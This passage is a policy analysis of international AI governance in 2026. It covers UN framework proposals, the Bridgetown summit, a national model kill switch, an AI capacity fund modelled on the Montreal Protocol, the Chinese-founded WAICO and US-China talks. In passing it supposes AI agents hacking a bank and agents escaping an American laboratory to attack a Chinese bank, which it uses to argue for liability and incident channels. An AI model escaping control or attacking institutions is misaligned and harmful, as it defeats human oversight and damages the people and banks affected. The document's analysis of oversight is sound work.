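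The Security Council could bind every state, as it did with Resolution 1540, but it is unlikely to restrain frontier developers because the United States and China can veto its resolutions.

On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested exploring a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions but leaves most specific duties to later agreements. Balakrishnan thought it was too late to halt AI development because of great-power rivalry and the money at stake. Singapore might also want an institution to do for AI some of what the International Telecommunication Union and the IAEA do in their fields. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, similarly called for a common legal framework.

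How well this approach works depends on how quickly the later agreements follow. Governments signed a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and two years later added the Montreal Protocol, which set limits on chemicals. They adopted the climate convention in 1992, but its first binding targets for cutting emissions, in the Kyoto Protocol, did not take effect until 2005. If an AI convention took that long to produce binding rules, the rules would cover models that were no longer in use.

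States with little capacity could join a framework convention at once, because their initial obligations would be light. They could then help write the detailed rules. Under the draft treaty to prevent superintelligence, by contrast, smaller states would see the rules only when the United States and China had nearly finished them.

### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. According to Xinhua, more than 250 people from governments, companies, testing institutes, universities and civil society took part. The organisers had expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts. They left military AI off the agenda and did not plan to negotiate a text.

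At the summit, Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica (2026), it would include shared safety measures and standards, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country could put these into practice. Guterres urged members to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

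It is unclear how strong this framework would be. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for technology, said before the summit that it was neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the day after the summit, Guterres told the Security Council that the framework needed "credible and independent oversight" and that companies must be accountable. A voluntary guide could be ready in a year, since much of the material already exists. To access unreleased models, independent overseers would need either the developers' consent or a law in the developers' home countries, and the United States had just rejected new global structures. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to lead most of the work.

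In a video message, President Macron argued that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to enter markets. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Making market access conditional would add a penalty, which Guterres's framework lacks, but authorities in the large markets would have to enforce it.

The summit ended with a "Call to Action" that urged governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South.

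### What capacity the UN has in mind

The scientific panel published a brief on capacity-building the day before the summit. Countries can use existing AI systems, adapt open models that anyone can download, or build their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel favours choosing technology to fit the problem, which for many countries means small systems for particular tasks in health or farming. A government could adapt an open model to its own language at modest cost, using rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. The panel found that data had the most potential for reuse but attracted the least investment.

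The panel also thinks countries can avoid many AI risks by taking this route. That is true of risks from the systems a country uses itself, such as bad medical advice in the local language, but the route does not protect a country from a cyberattack or disease that someone abroad produced with a frontier model.

Preparation for such attacks is very uneven. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Rich governments have gaps too. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports OECD figures showing that 83% of member countries have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment.

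UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* (2026) is most useful for oversight where it covers testing in local languages. Like the institutes' joint tests, the brief found weaker protections in some languages, and it recommends writing test questions with native speakers. A set of questions in Kiswahili or a Caribbean creole can help developers improve a product and regulators check it.

The UN is setting up a network of national centres to spread skills. By the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 14 countries had nominated institutions, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. They included Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Guinea, India, Rwanda and Trinidad and Tobago. Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* (2026) reports that the number was over 20 by July.

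Of those first 14, only Kenya also had its own seat in the testing institutes' network, though the EU's seat covers Slovakia. The countries that want training are therefore mostly in the UN centres' network, while most of the government evaluators who could provide it are in the institutes' network. An agreement for the institutes to train staff from the UN centres would cost far less than founding new institutes.

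Participants in Bridgetown also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, so that every country had access to a basic level of computing power. Testing a model takes much less of this than training one. Llama 3.1 405B, which three institutes tested together, has 405 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they take up 405 gigabytes:

8 chips × 80 gigabytes = 640 gigabytes

One server with eight such chips could therefore run the model, with some memory to spare. If each region reserved a few servers for public testers, small states could examine most downloadable models without buying hardware. They would still need the companies' permission to examine closed models thoroughly.

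### A right to switch a model off

Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley made the summit's most specific demand on behalf of small states. An interviewer asked whether an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and whether the government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. Mottley said yes to both, and wanted the kill switch to be "a condition of the sale".

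A government could write such a clause into its contracts or make it a condition for doing business in the country. The company would block accounts registered there when the government ordered it to. Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026 shows that companies can do this.

A national switch would protect against a model that began behaving dangerously inside a country's own hospitals or banks, but not against an attacker using the same model from abroad or a model that people had already downloaded. It could also cause harm if a hospital relied on the model and had no backup.

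Barbados is a small market, so a company might leave rather than accept the clause. The Caribbean states could demand it together, or the proposed UN framework could include a standard version for companies to offer everywhere. Governments would still have to pass the necessary laws, which can take a long time even when the politics are easy. Barbados, for example, has yet to report a law implementing the chemical weapons treaty.

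### The proposed fund

The 2024 advisers wanted a global fund to pay for shared computing, data, testing tools and safety work. In the Global Digital Compact, UN members asked Guterres to suggest voluntary ways of financing AI capacity, and his report came out in July 2025. Its aim was for every country to reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* (2025). The options included charitable money, cheap loans, credits for computing time and shared regional centres.

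In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund. UN Geneva (2026) quotes him as saying this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. He was still preparing recommendations for the fund in July, and it remained a proposal in November.

If 150 developing countries shared the $3 billion target equally, each would get $20 million. An office with ten evaluators paid $100,000 each and $500,000 of rented computing would cost $1.5 million a year, so $20 million would fund it for about 13 years. The target is large enough to make a real difference to oversight if the money arrives and governments spend it on oversight.

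Guterres presented the fund in New Delhi as a way to spread AI to everyone, "including the businesses building AI". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but that the global South needed to adopt it faster. If the fund were spent on adoption, much of the money would go to companies that sell chips, cloud services and models, and the recipients would have more AI to oversee without necessarily having anyone to oversee it.

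The capacity to build and use AI partly overlaps with the capacity to oversee it. Both require engineers, computing power and local data, and a government that has never used an AI system will struggle to regulate one. But oversight also requires skills that people do not learn by building a chatbot for farmers, such as reading a data centre's logs. Reserving 10% of the fund for evaluation, incident response and regulators would provide $300 million, more than twice the test-ban organisation's yearly budget.

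### The fund that helped save the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, probably has the most successful fund for helping poor states comply with a treaty. China and India stayed out of the protocol at first, partly because replacing the chemicals would be expensive. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, and both countries joined soon afterwards.

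The fund pays the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory had to spend $2 million on new equipment but would save $500,000 in running costs, the fund could pay the remaining $1.5 million. It also supports offices in more than 140 developing countries that collect data, license imports and report to the treaty's secretariat. These offices often have only a few staff, much like the example state's regulator.

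| | Multilateral Fund | Proposed AI fund |
|---|---|---|
| Money | More than $4 billion since 1991; $965 million agreed for 2024 to 2026 | $3 billion target |
| Who pays | Richer members, on a scale based on the UN's | Voluntary donors |
| What it pays for | The extra cost of meeting treaty duties | Computing, data, skills and safety work |
| What recipients must do | Phase out listed chemicals by set dates | Nothing yet |
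| Who decides | Seven developing and seven richer countries | Not settled |

Developing countries also got a grace period, usually ten years, before the main limits applied to them. Richer members stopped making and using CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by 1996, with a few exemptions, and developing countries stopped by 2010. A country that missed a target usually agreed a plan with new dates and could keep receiving help while it followed that plan. The protocol restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, which gave countries another reason to join. Every UN member has now joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the listed ozone-destroying substances.

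Money did not remove the need for monitoring. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 were rising again. They later used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. China had received money from the fund to close its CFC industry. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. The official figures alone would not have revealed the problem. An AI fund would have no emissions to measure in the air, so it would need inspectors or chip records to check its results.

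The Multilateral Fund also had an easier job. Members knew which chemicals to replace, and the replacements existed or were being developed. Once a factory had converted, the work was mostly done, whereas an AI regulator has to learn about new models every few months.

A ten-year grace period would be far too long for AI, and it would be better to set different deadlines for different duties. The example state could let inspectors into its data centre from the first day, because that takes little skill, and have two or three years to hire people who could assess what the inspectors found. If the grace period also covered access, such states would attract developers who wanted to avoid inspection.

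### What the example state would get

So far, the example state can send a delegate to the Dialogue and read the panel's reports. It has no duties to either body that it could fail to meet. It could easily sign the Call for Control, and its foreign minister could then help decide what the proposed institution should do, but its five regulators would still know no more about what the chips in the data centre were doing.

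The proposals of autumn 2026 could change this in stages. The risk management framework might give the regulators a standard form for incident reports and a list of tests to request from the operator. A regional chip pool would let them run the tests in their own language. They could use money from the fund to hire two or three evaluators or share a larger team with neighbouring states, although AI companies could easily offer the evaluators better pay.

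The state is better placed than Barbados to use a kill switch, because it could order the data centre's operator to shut down the chips and send police if the operator refused. That would stop whatever was running in the building, but a commercial model would probably be running in other countries too.

### Vetoes, speed and starting without everyone

Oweke told Stokel-Walker that the calls from AI companies were unlikely to change anything material at the UN in the short run. Governments can review the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue only in 2027 or 2028, and giving the UN a larger role would mean convincing the United States, which Oweke called "an extremely uphill task". Oweke added that the companies now asking governments to cooperate had mostly failed to take part in UN discussions on AI.

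The veto exists only in the Security Council, so it is a smaller obstacle than it looks. Any member can propose a resolution in the General Assembly at any time, and the Assembly approved the panel despite American opposition. But the Assembly can only recommend that states act, and a treaty binds only the states that join it.

*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) proposes an international agency that could start without every state. Both authors worked on the advisory body that declined to propose such an agency in 2024. The agency would keep a shared base of evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reports, train regulators, and give states a trusted place to share information about frontier risks, but it would not license models. Willing states such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore could begin by building on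 the testing institutes' network, and the United States and China could join later.

A coalition could do all this without American or Chinese consent, and small states would benefit from the training even if neither power joined. But the coalition could not inspect the laboratories that matter most. Similarly, the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons passed with 122 votes, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

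Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggests that the UN focus on cross-border problems, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them, so that no country would have to build its own system. This would not need a treaty or a new agency, and the example state would receive warnings at the same time as everyone else.

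## The World AI Cooperation Organization and plans led by the great powers

China began building an AI organisation before most other governments had taken up the idea. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. WAICO already has a treaty and members, unlike the institution in the Call for Control, which is still only an idea to explore. But WAICO's main job is to spread AI to developing countries, and its founders have not described how it could find out what a frontier developer is doing.

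### What the members agreed to

The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). It aims to promote cooperation on AI and its governance, and to steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". It covers only civilian uses, as Sytnik (2026) explains in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Each member has one vote on WAICO's council, which tries to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if that fails.

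The organization had 38 members by mid-August. At that size, a two-thirds decision takes 26 votes, so any 13 members could block it together, but China could not block it alone. China therefore has less formal control than it has in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it also founded. There it holds about 26% of the votes, enough to block the biggest decisions, which need 75%.

WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a body that coordinates communications policy among former Soviet states. Xinhua (2026) says its three priorities are to build capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation, to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and to support the UN's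 role in governing the technology.

None of these functions includes inspecting data centres, testing models or setting binding safety rules. Xinhua adds that membership will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. That wording allows necessary constraints, but it is meant to reassure governments that they are not joining an inspectorate. Common technical standards could help with oversight if they covered incident reports or test methods, but they could just as easily cover only file formats.

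The table shows who signed in July. It combines regional totals from The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) with names from Digital Policy Alert's *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

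| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 13, including China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan | Brunei, Iran, Viet Nam |
| Africa | 10, including Algeria, Ethiopia and South Africa | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first member to ratify and would now work to get the organisation running (Yicai, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November (Vesti, 2026). WAICO therefore had no track record to assess at the start of December.

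### Five thousand training places

At the Shanghai conference, President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That averages 1,000 a year, nearly twice as many people as the test-ban organisation's training events reached in 2025. If some 130 developing countries shared the places equally, each would get nearly eight a year.

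Eight training places a year would be more than enough for a small regulator. The content of the courses matters more, since learning to use AI does not teach an official to oversee it. China itself promised the places, so it will presumably choose the teachers and the syllabus. Members could use their votes on the council to ask for courses on evaluation and incident response, which would be very useful to countries left out of the testing institutes' network.

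### Why states join, and what China gains

Analysts quoted by The Next Web describe WAICO as a body for developing countries outside Western arrangements such as the EU's AI Act and the G7 process. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". China can also offer them capable models, which Chinese developers publish for anyone to download cheaply and which Beijing presents as a public good.

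UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO gives each member a seat with a full vote and asks for little in return, so a government with no AI industry has few reasons to refuse to join.

Critics see the organisation as a way for China to gain influence. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, places it in a contest between the United States and China to set global norms for AI, which he compares with the Cold War. Sytnik, who sits on a Russian expert council on BRICS, asks whether WAICO will turn the global South's numerical majority into technological strength or only extend China's influence.

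China could gain influence without winning any votes. Suppose a health ministry sends its engineers to a course in Shanghai, where they learn to work with Chinese models. WAICO then agrees on technical standards that those models already meet, and its matching service introduces the ministry to a Chinese supplier. A few years later, switching to another supplier would mean retraining the staff and rebuilding the software. American companies win customers in a similar way, and the ministry may still be better off than it was without AI. The problem for oversight would come if somebody found a serious danger in a Chinese model. WAICO's staff would work in Shanghai and rely on China for much of what they offered members, so they would have strong reasons to stay quiet.

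China's wider policy also makes a stricter WAICO less likely. In July, China gave the UN a position paper based on "digital sovereignty", the idea that each country may choose its own path in digital technology. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as the doctrine behind WAICO. Small states can use the principle to resist pressure from large ones, but it also gives China grounds to refuse inspectors.

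### Belonging to both camps

Stanciuc reported that in August Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese camps. A similar attempt failed in 2015, when the United States urged its allies to stay out of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Britain joined anyway, and Germany, France and Italy soon followed. The United States has more to withhold this time, since its companies design most of the leading AI chips.

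Some governments have joined initiatives on both sides. Kazakhstan's minister for AI signed the Shanghai agreement in July, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said that WAICO could become a leading institution. In September Kazakhstan was also among the first to sign the Call for Control, as was South Africa. The two commitments are reasonably consistent, since WAICO offers skills and technology while the Call is about testing and oversight. Xinhua says that membership does not affect a country's cooperation with others. If both powers accepted that, countries like Kazakhstan could pass test methods and incident reports between groups that otherwise share little.

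### What a stricter organisation would need

Eight days after the signing, the Chinese legal scholar Jianyun Huang argued in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) for a much stronger WAICO. Huang's version would set binding safety standards and monitor compliance. It would begin with a framework convention and add duties through later protocols. One protocol could create a facility to evaluate frontier models, and another could create a shared pool of computing power, each with its own voting rules. Richer members would pay into a fund for technology transfer.

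Huang also points to civil aviation, where a state that departs from an international standard must notify ICAO. Huang credits the resulting visibility with encouraging states to comply. Under a similar rule for AI, a country without evaluators would report that it could not yet test models. Even a very small office could do that, and donors would know where to send help. But a capable state could report a departure every year and never change anything, so the rule would work best with deadlines.

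The evaluation facility would be the hardest part to obtain. China is the only WAICO member with a large share of frontier development, so the facility would mostly test Chinese models. It could download the open ones, but to test a model before release, it would need China to compel its companies to provide access, which is hard to reconcile with digital sovereignty.

South Africa has proposed pursuing the same goal more narrowly, through a BRICS mechanism for independent scientific evaluation. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and at least seven of its members have signed the WAICO agreement. The group has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, but it has already built one working institution, the New Development Bank, which opened in Shanghai in 2015 with equal shares and votes for the five founders.

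A BRICS evaluation team could start with open models and the public versions of closed ones. India and Brazil have researchers who could staff it, and it could test in languages that American and British institutes rarely cover. Its independence would depend on who chose the evaluators and whether China could delay a report. A panel whose members served fixed terms and could publish without the governments' approval would be more credible. But the team would still see little of unreleased American models, because American developers have no obvious reason to show them to a group that includes China and Russia.

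### An American-led body with China inside

In May 2026 OpenAI supported a body that the United States would lead and China would join. Unlike WAICO and the testing institutes' network, it would include both of the main countries developing frontier models. It would also put OpenAI's own government in charge of overseeing OpenAI, so other countries would want a way to challenge the body's findings.

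The IAEA shows that rivals can join an organisation that one of them started. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, its first director general was a former US congressman, and the Soviet Union was a founding member, though Soviet diplomats opposed its safeguards until about 1963. The United States never had a veto on its Board, and China would probably ask for similar limits on American control of an AI organisation.

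The American government is a more immediate obstacle. An American company can propose that the United States lead an organisation, but only the government can agree to that, and it rejected new global governance at the Security Council in September.

### The talks from September to November 2026

The two governments also talked to each other while they argued at the UN. In July they were preparing for their first official AI talks under President Trump, according to The Next Web. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

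An incident channel is a modest but useful step. If AI agents that escaped from an American laboratory attacked a Chinese bank, American officials could use the channel to explain what had happened before China concluded that the attack was deliberate. The channel would help only if the other side answered, which it might not do in an AI crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

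Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The statements are compatible, but neither commits a laboratory to doing anything.

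US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would be the most concrete result of the talks, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that it appeared in no written statement released afterwards. When Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included it in their written accounts. Either side can now say that Bessent's version was never agreed, or that "involved" means less than it seems to, and other states have no text to hold them to.

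### Would an agreement between two governments be enough?

One argument for a two-power agreement is that a limit enforced by both the United States and China would cover most frontier training, since they have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known clusters. Two governments can also settle details faster than 193 can. The United States and the Soviet Union worked this way on nuclear weapons, and most of the large cuts in warheads since the 1980s came from these two countries, which owned nearly all of them.

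AI's concentration may not last as long. Together, the two powers have about nine times as much of this computing power as everyone else. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds a year, as the draft treaty to prevent superintelligence assumes, the requirement would shrink by the same factor in two years:

3 × 3 = 9

A project elsewhere with a ninth of the computing power could therefore reach a given capability about two years later. It could get there sooner by starting from a released model. An agreement between two powers would provide valuable time, but it would need more members after that.

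A plan led by the United States and China would need some other governments from the start. The two countries could restrict their own laboratories, but without help from the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, they would struggle to keep new chips from going elsewhere. They also could not stop someone in a third country from misusing a model that is already public.

Other states might join a plan led by the great powers in the way they joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty, with no end date. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to parts of the text, and the final version contained stronger promises on disarmament and peaceful nuclear technology. It also had an initial term of 25 years, after which the members decided to extend it. The two powers wrote most of the rules,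 but the other countries bargained for these changes in return, and nearly all of them eventually joined.

Broad consent is also not enough by itself. WAICO's members joined freely and vote as equals, but the United States is not a member and the organisation has no rules to enforce. An agreement between the United States and China that covered frontier AI training and required prompt warnings to other governments would reduce the danger more in the next two years than WAICO can in its present form. Other states would have good reason to want a date for renegotiating that agreement.

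### The example state joins WAICO

The example state could sign the Shanghai agreement without hiring anyone. Nobody would inspect its data centre or give its five-person regulator a low rating, and it would have no oversight duty it could fail to meet. Its vote would count as much as China's. It could expect a few training places a year, though sending one official away for three months would leave the regulator with four.

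The choice would be harder if an American company owned the data centre. The owner might worry about future chip supplies if Washington began treating WAICO members as part of the Chinese camp. The government could answer that Kazakhstan belongs to both sides, but Kazakhstan is much larger and has oil and uranium to sell. If a Chinese company owned the data centre, the regulators might have to question a company whose own government was training them.

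Membership would be most useful if the state asked for specific things. It could request a course on reading data-centre logs and a common incident form that operators in every member state had to use. It could also ask China to pass on warnings it receives through its incident channel with the United States, though China would have no duty to agree. Without such a promise, the example state's government might be the last to learn of an incident involving chips on its own territory, even if the two powers had discussed it.
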